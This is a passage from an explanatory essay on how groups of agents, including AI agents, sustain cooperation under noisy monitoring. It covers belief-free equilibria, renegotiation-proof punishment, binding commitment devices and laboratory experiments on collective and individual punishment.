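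Shigenaka and colleagues improve on this kind of punishment by adding another action to the game. An agent that takes it gets the same payoff as if it had cooperated, but its partner loses an amount α. A software agent might, for example, do its share of a joint task but withhold the result from its partner for a round. Under their one-shot punishment strategy, an agent takes this action for one round after each bad signal and otherwise cooperates. The signal now has three possible values, one for each action, and each of the two wrong values appears with probability ε. The strategy is an equilibrium if

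α ≥ g/(δ(1 − 3ε)).

When g is 0.5, δ is 0.99 and ε is 0.02, α must be at least 0.54. Honest agents punish each other by mistake in 2% of rounds, so the arrangement is worth about 0.99. Shigenaka and colleagues prove that, for two players, no belief-free equilibrium of their game does better than the best strategies of this type. They also extend the strategy to larger groups.

### What happens when preferences are private

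Both rules depend on agents being indifferent between their options. In the two-agent example, an agent that sees a bad signal is supposed to defect with probability 0.58, but it expects the same payoff from any other probability. Barton (2026) argues in *(Ab)using Indifference* that indifference is too weak a basis for cooperation, because agents are almost never exactly indifferent and nobody else knows their exact preferences.

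Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 0.49 in some rounds and 0.51 in others, and that its partner can't see which. Under the rule, cooperating also raises the agent's payoff from later rounds by 0.5. The agent therefore cooperates when the immediate loss is 0.49, even after a bad signal, and defects when it is 0.51, even after a good one. Its behaviour depends on the size of that loss rather than on what its partner did, so the partner loses its reason to cooperate.

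Barton proves a general version for preferences that vary privately over a continuous range. Agents then don't base their actions on private information that doesn't affect their preferences, and in the rounds where an equilibrium is meant to be belief-free, they can play only one-shot equilibria. This holds even when the private differences are very small. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents again defect in those rounds, as long as the differences are too small to make anyone prefer to cooperate in a single round.

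The one-shot punishment strategy may fail for the same reason, since its punisher is indifferent between cooperating and punishing. If punishing left an agent slightly worse off than cooperating, no agent would punish. Shigenaka and colleagues leave that case to future work. Relying on watchers who neither gain nor lose by their reports may fail too, because Barton's result also covers communication. A watcher with even a slight private preference for one report would send that report regardless of what it had seen.

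Barton names several ways to escape the result:

- The private information may affect the agent's own payoff. An agent that dislikes lying has a reason to report what it saw, and one that prefers to retaliate after a bad signal has a reason to punish.
- The agents' signals may be slightly correlated, in which case a bad signal tells an agent something about what the others will do.
- Agents may randomise, or act differently according to their private preferences, so that a bad signal is evidence of a real defection. Equilibria of this kind are called belief-based, and Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection works on the same principle.

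Barton's objection does not apply to public signals, because each agent expects the others to respond to them. Barton shows that agents with both public signals and noisy, independent private ones ignore the private ones in any equilibrium without private randomisation. This gives the designer of a pact a strong reason to publish the evidence.

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) study a large population in which each agent sees a few of its partner's past actions. They find that a small fraction of agents committed to fixed strategies is enough to undo both contagion and belief-free equilibria. If g is less than ℓ and agents see at least two actions, a more tolerant rule still works. Agents cooperate with partners who have no visible defections, sometimes defect against those with one, and always defect against those with two or more. If g is greater than ℓ, the only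 equilibrium that survives in their main model is for every ordinary agent to defect.

Barton also gives an informal argument for leniency. In a belief-based equilibrium, noisier signals make it harder to tell a defection from an error, so real defections must become more common for a bad signal to remain believable evidence of defection. More agents will choose to defect only if the punishment is milder. Many other models, including the two-agent rule above, imply instead that agents must respond more severely to noisier signals to keep cooperation worthwhile.

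## Renegotiation and binding commitments

When the evidence is public, agents can coordinate to cancel a punishment as well as to start one. After a public alarm, no agent gains by cooperating while the others defect, but all of them would gain by resuming cooperation together. In the running example (δ = 0.99, g = 0.5, alarms in 2% of honest rounds and 60% of rounds with one defection), each agent expects a payoff of 0 after grim trigger's first alarm. Restarting the pact would raise that to 0.34. One agent only has to propose that they overlook the alarm "just this once", as Farrell and Maskin (1989) put it in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*. But an agent that expects the others to agree can cheat, gain 0.5 and lose nothing. Because all the agents can foresee this, the threat of punishment doesn't deter cheating.

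Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give an example with two rounds. Each of two players gets 4 if both cooperate fully, 3 if both choose a moderate option and 1 if both choose a bad one. A player can get 5 by switching to the moderate option while the other cooperates fully. The moderate and bad outcomes are both equilibria of the one-shot game, so the players can agree to cooperate fully in the first round, then choose the moderate option if nobody cheated and the bad one if somebody did. A player who cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But if the players can talk again before the second round, they will choose the moderate option whatever happened in the first. Full cooperation then fails in the first round, and each player ends up with a total of 6 instead of 7.

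Renegotiation removes the threat of punishment completely only if it is sure to succeed. In the running example, ending cooperation after one alarm in 113 is enough to deter cheating. If the agents negotiate once after each alarm and never cooperate again if they fail, grim trigger still works as long as at least one negotiation in 113 fails. The pact is more valuable when failure is only occasional, because most false alarms then do no harm. But if the agents can try again before every round, each attempt must fail at least 47% of the time to deter cheating. Software agents that negotiate quickly and reliably could easily fail less often than that, and so lose their deterrent.

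### Which punishments survive renegotiation

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, propose a test for whether players would still carry out their threats if they could talk. The test applies to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened so far. Such an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no situation that can arise under it is strictly worse for every player than another that can also arise under it. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently proposed the same condition and called it internal consistency.

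With two agents, grim trigger gives each an expected payoff of 0.34 before the first alarm and 0 after it. Both agents prefer the first, so grim trigger fails the test. A one-round pause also fails, because each agent expects 0.98 before an alarm and 0.97 just after one, and both would rather avoid even this small loss.

A pact whose members always fare alike cannot both pass this test and deter violations. If an alarm changes the members' prospects, they all prefer the same outcome, either alarm or no alarm, and the pact fails the test. To pass, it must offer the same prospects with or without an alarm, which gives nobody a reason to avoid one. Farrell and Maskin use this reasoning to show that players of a variant of stone, paper, scissors gain nothing from repeating the game beyond what they could get by playing once.

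A bad arrangement can still be weakly renegotiation-proof. Agents that always defect pass the test because their expected payoffs never change. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, which rules out an equilibrium if its players would all prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In some games, no equilibrium meets the strong version.

### Making the defector compensate the other player

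A punishment can survive renegotiation if someone benefits from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector can do penance by cooperating for a set number of rounds while the other player defects. Both then cooperate again. If the defector refuses, the penance starts again.

Farrell and Maskin's version of the game is the running example with ℓ at 0.5 and every payoff doubled. Suppose that both agents observe everything correctly and that penance lasts one round. An agent that defects gains 0.5. In the next round it gets −0.5 instead of 1, a loss of 1.5, so the threat deters when

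0.5 ≤ 1.5δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

The defector must also be willing to do its penance. If it refuses, it gets 0 instead of −0.5 now, but it faces the same penance in the next round, when it could otherwise have earned 1. The comparison is the same as before, so the agent accepts if δ is at least 1/3, which is also the threshold for grim trigger under perfect observation.

The other agent gets 1.5 during the penance, and would get only 1 if it agreed to forget the matter. It therefore turns down any proposal to do so. (If the agents can pay each other, the defector could buy its way out, but the other agent would want at least 0.5, the whole of the original gain.)

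According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only constant mutual defection would survive renegotiation in this game. The 1989 article refuted the conjecture. An earlier version, van Damme (1986), proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible, individually rational outcome (one that gives each player at least what it could secure alone) with punishments that always benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin note that mutual cooperation survives renegotiation for exactly the same discount factors that sustain it without renegotiation.

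The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable, because one player can do very well while the other does very badly. Farrell and Maskin also consider two patient firms that could share a monopoly's profit. Without renegotiation, the firms could sustain any split that left both with some profit. If they can renegotiate, each must receive more than a ninth of the profit when they choose quantities, and almost a third when they choose prices. This is because a firm would have to flood the market or cut its own price sharply to punish a rival that already earns very little, and it would then want to call off the punishment too. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistaken step in the proof of the theorem behind these results, but the theorem's sufficient conditions still hold.

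Penance can also work in groups. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) studies a community whose members meet in pairs. When everyone sees all conduct without error, a defector has to work while its next partner shirks, and everyone else keeps cooperating. This sustains as much cooperation as the threat that the whole community will stop cooperating. The paper attributes earlier, more pessimistic results partly to the assumption that all players behave alike during a punishment.

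Groups raise a further difficulty because some members may make a deal without the rest. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for more than two players. Ali and colleagues address secret deals between pairs, but not within larger coalitions.

### Why a collective alarm gets in the way

Penance is possible only if the agents can identify a cheater, or at least a likely one. Suppose two agents each have their own public report, with the error rates of the running example, and an agent with a bad report does one round of penance. An agent that cheats then loses an expected 0.86 of a round, more than its gain of 0.5. Honest agents sometimes do penance because of a mistaken report, but they also benefit from the other's penance, and the arrangement is worth about 0.98 to each. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) gives a more general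 condition for noisy public signals: if the players' prospects are efficient whatever has happened, they can never unanimously prefer another equilibrium.

Suppose AI agents that share a fishery agree to limit their catches. A low fish count doesn't show which agent broke the agreement and should be punished. If the agents instead punish the whole group by all abandoning their limits, they all lose, so they all want to return to the agreement.

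The agents could choose a scapegoat at random. In the two-agent example, suppose a lottery picks one agent after each alarm to do two rounds of penance. Each agent then loses about one round per alarm on average, which is enough to deter cheating, and the pact is worth 0.98. Once the lottery has picked someone, the other agent refuses to cancel the penance because it benefits from it. But the draw has to happen at the same moment as the alarm, because if the agents can talk in between, both would rather skip the lottery. In an honest group, the scapegoat would also always be innocent. These results come from a calculation, and no one is known to have tried the design.

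Some collective pacts can survive under a different theory of renegotiation, proposed by Pearce (1987) and described by Farrell and Maskin. In this theory, players give up a punishment only if some other credible arrangement would never leave them as badly off. Grim trigger still fails, because a pact with short pauses never leaves its members with nothing. But a pause only just severe enough to deter cheating can survive. Any new agreement that deterred cheating would need equally costly pauses, so the agents can't claim that it would be better. Which theory fits depends on whether agents treat a cancelled punishment as an isolated exception or as evidence of how they will handle every later alarm.

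### Binding the agents in advance

Agents could avoid the problem by giving up the power to renegotiate. They might put the punishment in code they can't change, sign a contract that executes automatically, or hand control to a mediator.

The most powerful form of commitment binds agents' conduct as well as their threats. Research on program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz (2004) helped establish, studies games in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this idea to players with private information. Each player submits a commitment device, which chooses an action in response to the other players'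 devices. If all players submit the agreed devices, the devices carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits a different device, the others' devices hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce.

These punishments respond to the device a player submitted, not to a noisy signal of its behaviour. The others therefore know who deviated and don't have to punish anyone for bad luck. Agents that can bind themselves this way have little need for a collective punishment pact. The pact matters where a contract can enforce the punishment but not the agents' conduct. For instance, a contract might be able to cut off everyone's access to a shared server but not check how carefully each agent did its work.

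Reading code can also cause false alarms. The simplest devices cooperate only with exact copies of the agreed ones, so they would punish an agent whose updated program behaved identically. Di Giovanni and Clifton build programs that avoid this by responding to what the others would do. In 2023 they wrote that existing systems could not achieve such mutual transparency.

Weaker commitment devices already exist, including smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how such devices fail. Whoever orders the transactions can see what others intend and exploit it. A mediator that vouches for private information can take bribes to misreport it, since no single agent can prove that the mediator lied. Agents can also try to block others' messages to a mediator. Cryptographic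 proofs can guarantee that a program ran as promised, but as of 2023 they made even a small neural network 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most deployed systems therefore relied on monitoring and later penalties, which brings back the problem of noisy evidence.

Even a perfect commitment device can act on false information. Sun and colleagues distinguish whether a commitment is credible from whether its inputs are accurate. If the fishing agents' contract ends cooperation after a low count, nobody will be able to stop it from doing so when a poor breeding season caused the low count.

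Agents may also choose to write renegotiation into their code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that work in three steps. Each program first works out what would happen if every program followed its default instructions. If the result is inefficient, it looks up the improvement that its own rule recommends. It adopts that improvement if the other program's rule recommends the same one, and otherwise follows its default. For example, two scheduling assistants that insist on different meeting times could both switch to a third time that each principal prefers to no meeting.

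DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each player always does at least as well in expectation with some program that can renegotiate as with one that never does. This does not show that threats in code will gradually acquire escape clauses, because the result concerns failures to coordinate in a single game and assumes players are certain that nobody will penalise a program for being willing to renegotiate. Members of a punishment pact have a reason to penalise such programs, since cheating would go unpunished if everyone's code contained a cancellation clause. They might therefore refuse to admit any agent whose program contained one.

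### Four ways to treat an alarm

An agreement can make punishment irrevocable, let the agents renegotiate it, give it a binding end date, or allow reversal only if the alarm is proved false. The table compares these designs in the running example, using calculated figures rather than experimental results.

| What follows an alarm | Value of the pact | Largest g it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable end of cooperation | 0.34 | 19 |
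| Free renegotiation that always succeeds | 0 | None |
| Binding pause of 1 round | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Binding pause of 10 rounds | 0.84 | 4.6 |
| Permanent end, reversed after 1 round on proof of error | 0.82 | 49 |
| Binding pause of 10 rounds, cut to 1 on proof of error | 0.96 | 5.4 |

The last two rows assume that an investigation takes one round, clears 90% of false alarms and never clears a real defection. Under those assumptions, being able to reverse a punishment strengthens the deterrent. Honest agents keep more of their future cooperation, so an agent has more to lose by defecting, and a defector is no more likely to escape punishment.

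The proof needed to excuse an alarm has to be something a guilty agent would find hard to produce, such as a signed log of its catches or an independent record showing that the fish bred badly. The fact that the pact deters cheating can't count as proof, because it would excuse every alarm and turn the design into free renegotiation.

The investigation can also fail by clearing cheats. Suppose a cheat can fake the evidence well enough to be cleared 90% of the time, as often as an honest group. The permanent version then deters temptations only up to about 5, instead of 49. It is still worth 0.82, since honest groups still escape most false alarms, but clearing 90% of groups at random would achieve the same result without the effort of an investigation.

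A fixed end date requires less of the group because nobody has to establish what happened. The agents need only a device that prevents them from ending the pause early. Returning to cooperation afterwards needs no enforcement because it is in their interest.

### The case for irrevocable punishment

Supporters of firm commitment can point to losses from renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin conclude that threats that survive renegotiation are generally less effective than the more severe threats available when players can't renegotiate. Ali and colleagues find a similar loss when each pair's conduct is private. A community that would collapse completely after a defection can sustain more cooperation than one whose pairs can secretly make peace. The difference becomes proportionally negligible as the community grows, because a defector has more partners to lose. However, their model contains no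 false alarms.

The argument for firmness is especially strong when an alarm does not identify a culprit. The group then has no obvious victim to compensate, and so no member with an interest in seeing the punishment through. Allowing exceptions also gives a cheat something to argue about, since guilty and innocent agents will both say the alarm was an error, and a language model may say so very persuasively. If agents know beforehand that no argument can reopen the matter, they have no reason to cheat in the hope of talking their way out. A permanent punishment may also be large enough to deter cheating even if the designers have badly underestimated the temptation.

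These are good reasons to make a punishment certain, but only the last is a reason to make it permanent. The agents can write a ten-round pause into the same contract, and they won't be able to talk each other into shortening it either. If designers fear that some temptations are too large for a ten-round pause to deter, they can make the pause longer.

A group with an imperfect commitment device may also be more likely to carry out a short punishment than a permanent one. Once grim trigger has ended cooperation, restarting the pact would be worth about 34 rounds of cooperation to each agent, while skipping a one-round pause would be worth about one. If the agents can bribe a mediator or find a way around their own contract, they therefore have over 30 times as much to gain from escaping the permanent punishment.

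## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters have tested several of these designs on people, usually students playing for small sums. *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports the closest test of a collective punishment pact. In its main treatment, a computer enforced the punishment, so nobody could renegotiate it.

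### A collective fine in groups of four

Mengel and colleagues put people into groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round, every member received 10 tokens to keep and another 20 that they could either keep or pay in full into a common pot. Each payment gave all four members 10 tokens. A member ended the round with 50 tokens if everyone contributed, 30 if nobody did, and 60 if only that member held back. Holding back gained a member 10 tokens, and full cooperation gave each member 20 more than no cooperation, so g was 0.5, as in the running example.

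After each round, the members learned exactly how much the group had contributed. Each member also received a separate signal about every other member, which was correct only 60% of the time. Two members could receive different signals about the same person.

Some groups could not punish. In others, a member could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from another member (individual punishment). In the rest, all four members could lose 20 tokens each, whatever they had contributed (collective punishment). Groups that could punish either decided on punishments after seeing the round's results or committed to them in advance. In the committed collective version, each member chose before the round whether to have a rule that fined everyone if anyone held back. The computer picked one member's choice at random, told the group whether the rule was in force, and applied it automatically.

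| Treatment | Groups | Members contributing, last ten rounds | Tokens per member, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 8 | 34% | 36.8 |
| Individual, decided afterwards | 12 | 29% | 33.5 |
| Individual, committed in advance | 23 | 50% | 35.1 |
| Collective, decided afterwards | 13 | 30% | 33.7 |
| Collective, committed in advance | 23 | 62% | 40.0 |

These averages follow from the paper's regressions. (One regression, with fewer observations, gives 66% and 41.5 tokens for the last row.) The committed collective fine raised contributions by 28 percentage points compared with no punishment. The gain in payoffs, 3.2 tokens, was only marginally significant. On a scale where the payoff is 0 with no cooperation and 1 with full cooperation, groups with the committed fine averaged 0.50 and groups that couldn't punish averaged 0.34.

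Groups with the committed collective fine also needed time to benefit from it. In the first 25 rounds, they earned about 4 tokens a round less than groups without punishment, because they were often fined. Over all 50 rounds they earned about 1 token less, a difference that is not significant. The case for the pact therefore depends on the trend in payoffs, which fell steadily in groups without punishment but held up in groups with the fine.

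Collective punishment without commitment did not help. A member who chose it after seeing a low total lost 20 tokens, as did everyone else, when contributions could no longer change. Mengel and colleagues suspect that too few people were willing to do this for the threat to be believed. Holmstrom had pointed out the same weakness in teams that are supposed to destroy their own output, and theories of renegotiation also give reason to expect it.

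When the fine was available, members voted for it only 46% of the time. Groups that wanted it were already more cooperative, so simply comparing rounds with and without it would exaggerate its effect. But because the computer picked one vote at random to decide, Mengel and colleagues could compare rounds with and without the fine in which the same number of members had voted for it.

| Votes for the fine | Contributing with it | Contributing without it | Tokens with it | Tokens without it |
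|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 of 4 | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 3 of 4 | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |

When only one member wanted the fine, imposing it on the group raised contributions a little and seems to have lowered payoffs, though neither difference was significant. When more members wanted it, the fine raised contributions sharply. Members may also have taken a vote for the fine as a sign that the voter intended to contribute. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity under Group Incentives*, imposed a similar scheme from outside, with high pay for everyone if the group met a target and low pay otherwise. Mengel and colleagues report that effort under this scheme rose at first but by the end was no higher than without it. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so they only suggest that choosing a pact makes it work better.

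Mengel, Weidenholzer and Mohlin (2021) reissued the study as *Collective Incentives and Cooperation with Imperfect Monitoring*. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

### An exact total and a one-round fine

This success is consistent with the theory, because the trigger had no noise. The group's total was always correct, so a group in which everyone contributed never paid the fine, and a group in which anyone held back always did. In the earlier notation, p was 0 and q was 1. The fine cost each member the equivalent of one round of cooperation, and half that amount would have been enough to deter members from holding back.

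The result would have been very different if the fine had depended on the noisy signals. Suppose the group had received one public report on each member, correct 60% of the time, and fined everyone after any bad report. A group of four honest members would have paid the fine in 87% of rounds, and a group of three honest members and one cheat would have paid it in 91%. A member who held back would then have gained 10 tokens and paid, on average, less than one extra token in fines.

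The punishment was also much milder than grim trigger, because it lasted only one round. It didn't depend on the threat of losing later cooperation, which is why people still contributed in the final round. In groups where the fine was in force, 94% of members contributed in that round. The experiment is good evidence that a binding group penalty can work when the group's result accurately reflects what its members did. It didn't test whether people can deter each other by threatening to stop cooperating.

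Groups of four are also small. Even if contributions are recorded without error, one person who holds back for any reason triggers the fine for everyone, and the others then have no reason to contribute. If members each contributed 94% of the time, independently, a group of four would avoid the fine in 78% of rounds and a group of 20 in only 29%. The theorem on large groups, which assumes independent noise, describes a similar difficulty.

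### Individual punishment on weak evidence

Individual punishment in the same experiment had to rely on far worse evidence than collective punishment did, so the results don't show that punishing individuals is inferior to punishing everyone. If all three of the others punish a member whenever their own signal is bad, a contributor loses an expected 18 tokens to punishment and someone who holds back loses 27. The punishment fails to deter because holding back gains 10 tokens and adds only 9 in expected punishment. It also costs each honest member 24 tokens a round, including the cost of punishing others, while cooperation produces only 20.

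Mengel and colleagues prove that, for the signals and payoffs they used, no equilibrium exists in which everyone contributes and commits to punishing after each bad signal. People who made such commitments still contributed more than those who punished afterwards, a difference that was at least marginally significant. But they punished so many contributors that they lost the benefit. Punishments and the cost of carrying them out took about 17% of their earnings before punishment, compared with 7% under the committed collective fine.

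Mengel and colleagues also ran 11 groups in which individual signals were wrong only 10% of the time, and ordinary individual punishment kept contributions high in those groups. By the same calculation, a member who held back would lose 36 tokens more to punishment than one who contributed, and an honest member would lose only 6 tokens a round. They then raised the noise because they wanted a setting in which individual punishment failed. The collective fine's advantage in the main experiment therefore depends on their deliberate choice to pair exact information about the group with poor information about its members.

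Noise was also harmful in other experiments with individual punishment. According to Mengel and colleagues, *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) found that contributions fell as noise increased. When noise was high, the power to punish raised neither contributions nor payoffs. People kept punishing even though they were often mistaken.

Punishment can lower earnings even when noise is quite low. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, studied groups of three in which a contributor looked like a non-contributor 10% of the time, but a non-contributor never looked like a contributor. Groups that could punish earned less in total than groups that couldn't. When Ambrus and Greiner made punishment more severe and cheaper to inflict, contributions stabilised at a high level and earnings recovered, but only to about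 what groups without punishment received.

With noisier signals, severe punishment greatly reduced payoffs. Mengel and colleagues let members of six groups take 30 tokens from another member at a cost of 5, with signals still 60% accurate. Contributions rose, as the incentives would suggest, since holding back now cost an expected 18 tokens more in punishment and gained only 10. But if everyone punished after every bad signal, a contributor would lose 42 of the 50 tokens that full cooperation provides. In the experiment, members kept about a third of what they had earned before punishment, and payoffs were roughly half those of groups that could not punish. Punishment in one round also predicted punishment in the next, which Mengel and colleagues compare to a vendetta.

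People can punish more carefully on poor evidence when they have to decide together. In a later experiment by Ambrus and Greiner (2017), also described by Mengel and colleagues, members voted on whom to punish. Voting raised contributions and payoffs above those under individual punishment, with and without noise, mainly because a majority rarely voted to punish people who had contributed. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) instead gave the power to punish to a single member. That also reduced punishment of contributors, but according to the paper's title it did not increase cooperation.

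### How people react to a bad signal

In experiments with pairs, people can punish only by defecting, and nobody tells them which rule to follow. Researchers call a strategy lenient if it does not defect after a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing, so grim trigger is neither lenient nor forgiving.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), the computer sometimes carried out the opposite of what a player had chosen. These errors did not clearly reduce cooperation, but players were more lenient and more forgiving than without errors. This summary comes from *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), which also reports its own experiment with 206 people and three kinds of observation.

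Some pairs saw each other's actions exactly. Others saw signals of those actions that were wrong 10% of the time. The signals were either public, so both players saw both, or private, so each player saw only the signal about the other's action. The rest of the game was the same for everyone. It continued after each round with probability 0.9, and g and ℓ were both about 0.36.

Under public observation, an honest pair following grim trigger would see at least one bad signal in 19% of rounds, so the strategy would be worth only 0.37. The mildest collective pact that deters defection would be worth 0.91, by the earlier formula. The table shows what people did in the last four games of each session, along with estimates of the strategies they used.

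| | Exact observation | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Players using grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Players using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Players using forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |
| Players who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |

Noise did not reduce cooperation, and people cooperated significantly more under public observation than when they saw everything. This result may depend on the details of the signal. In an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), players saw a single number that varied continuously, and cooperation and payoffs fell as that number became noisier. In both experiments, people became more lenient under noise. In the earlier one, they reacted to a narrower range of bad values when noise was high, much as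 a cartel can lower its trigger price.

Some players also used a strategy that Aoyagi and colleagues call Sum2. The player keeps a running score between −2 and 2, adding one after a good signal and subtracting one after a bad signal, and cooperates as long as the score isn't negative. An estimated 20% of players used Sum2 with private signals and 11% with public ones, but none did with exact observation. Sum2 resembles a tolerant trigger, except that good signals can cancel bad ones and a player can return to cooperation. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on efficiency.

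The cooperation with private signals is surprising because, in theory, an agent that is sure its partner cooperated should ignore a bad signal. These players had no reason to be sure, since about 39% of them defected in the first round. After a first bad signal, the probability that the partner had really defected was about 85%, so punishing made sense. Punishing makes sense for the same reason in Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection, but in the experiments nobody had to arrange the right number of defectors.

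People in the experiment reacted less strongly to noisy signals than to exact ones, whereas the simplest belief-free equilibrium requires the opposite. With exact observation, the cooperation rate was 35 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one. The difference was only 25 points with noisy public signals and 30 with noisy private ones. Matsushima and Toyama (2013), whom Aoyagi and colleagues cite, also found that people reacted less when private signals were less accurate. Both results fit Barton's argument that noise should make agents more lenient.

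Private information is more damaging when people keep changing partners. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which members of groups of 6 or 14 met a random partner every round and knew only what had happened in their own matches. Contagious grim trigger could in theory have sustained cooperation in these groups, but cooperation broke down. Fixed pairs, by contrast, cooperated more as they gained experience. In later experiments, Camera and Casari found that cooperation in groups with changing partners was fragile and possible only when the groups were very small. These experiments had no signal errors, so noise can't explain the failure.

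### When noise makes people harsher

People do not always become more lenient under noise. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022), players could only infer what their partner had done from their own payoff, to which the computer added a random amount. The game again continued with probability 0.9. People cooperated less with this noise than without it. They mostly played tit for tat when payoffs had no noise, but with noise more of them always defected, and those who did respond to their partner mostly used grim trigger.

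Evans and Sesmero suggest two reasons, both concerning missed defections. A player who might miss a defection may defect first to avoid being exploited, and a player whose own defections are hard to detect may expect to get away with them. These players often doubted that the threat of punishment had deterred everyone, whereas much of the theory of false alarms assumes that it has.

The players could have drawn better conclusions from their payoffs. In the paper's worked example, a cooperator expects 48 if the partner cooperates and 13 if the partner defects, and the random amount ranges from −24 to 24. A payoff below 24 is therefore possible only if the partner defected. A player who punished only after such a payoff would never punish a cooperating partner and would still catch 73% of defections. With g at about 0.5 in this example, the expected loss of future cooperation would be more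 than enough to deter defection. Players who defected at the first suspicion gave up this protection against punishing a cooperating partner. Perhaps the rule would have been more obvious if the computer had reported signals with a stated error rate, as in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues.

Grim trigger can also do harm when it punishes only proven defection. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, gave pairs of players public signals about their actions that were wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, and were independent if they had not. Two different signals therefore proved that exactly one player had defected. Grim trigger using this test would never punish a pair who had both cooperated, and it would detect a lone defection 68% of the time. Full cooperation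 was an equilibrium in this treatment. In the other treatment, the signals were always independent, and no equilibrium based on the public signals could sustain cooperation.

More than half the players with matching signals understood the test and used it, most of them in a grim trigger strategy. Yet they cooperated no more than the players with independent signals. Some people did defect, and under grim trigger both they and their partners were then punished permanently. Players with independent signals couldn't prove a defection and left more bad signals unpunished. In theory, grim trigger does the most harm through false alarms. It produced none here, but it still lost its advantage because players couldn't return to cooperation after a real defection.

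### What people say after a bad signal

Economists studying cartels have often concluded that members need to talk to keep an agreement going when evidence is noisy. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, tested this with exact, public and private observation. Some pairs could not communicate, some could chat before the first round, and others could chat before every round. An earlier version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), reports 458 participants, signals that were wrong 10% of the time, and games that continued after each round with probability 0.8. The temptation was larger than in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, with g at 1 and ℓ at 2.

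A chat before the first round led to very high cooperation at the start of a game under all three kinds of observation. Cooperation stayed high when observation was exact, but when signals were noisy and could cast doubt on the initial agreement, it declined over the following rounds unless the players could keep talking. Communication also made players more lenient and forgiving.

Many people reported their bad private signals, although an agent may gain by hiding them. In the online appendix by Dvorak and Fehrler, pairs with private signals could talk before every round. When players who had cooperated and seen only good signals received their first bad one, they told their partner about it in 64% of cases. Some did so by mentioning their payoff, which revealed the signal. The partner can then explain the bad signal as bad luck, although a defector can say the same thing.

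People hardly ever used the chats to make a punishment pact. Coders found a proposal that both players cooperate in about 25% of the pieces of text they examined, and a threat to punish defection permanently in about 0.3%. Veiled threats were equally rare. Players relied more on promises and explanations than on explicit threats. They may have thought the threat too obvious to mention, or may not have wanted to spoil a friendly agreement.

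Free conversation might also weaken punishment, because players can agree to skip it. *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti, 2013) tested this in a game with noisy public signals. It adapted Pearce's theory of renegotiation and, as Dvorak and Fehrler explain, compared only simple arrangements in which both players behave alike. In some treatments the theory predicted less cooperation than the players could otherwise sustain, but they didn't cooperate less in those treatments.

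Results from games without noise are mixed. Dvorak and Fehrler report that Cooper and Kühn (2014) also found no reduction in cooperation where renegotiation should have caused one. But in an experiment by Andersson and Wengström (2012), messages before a two-stage game were less effective when the players could talk again between the stages, and cooperation was slightly lower.

The evidence does not show that people carry out punishments that would hurt everyone. In the chats studied by Dvorak and Fehrler, people hardly ever approved a threat of punishment, so there may have been few agreed punishments to cancel, and explicit renegotiation was even rarer. Players also hardly ever proposed the kind of penance that survives renegotiation, in which one player cooperates while the other defects; among pairs who could talk before every round, such proposals made up at most about 1% of the text.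 In the experiment by Mengel and colleagues, where the group had to decide on a costly collective punishment after the fact, the threat failed. These results suggest that people often restore cooperation without following any punishment scheme to which these tests would apply.

### From students to software agents

Some of these results depend on incentives that would be much the same for software. An agent that loses 20 tokens whenever the group misses its target has the same reason to contribute as a student does, if the total is accurate and the agent expects the others to contribute. A computer enforced the fine in the experiment, and one might do the same among software agents. The failure of collective punishment without commitment is also relevant to any agents that can later decline to carry out a punishment that would harm themselves.

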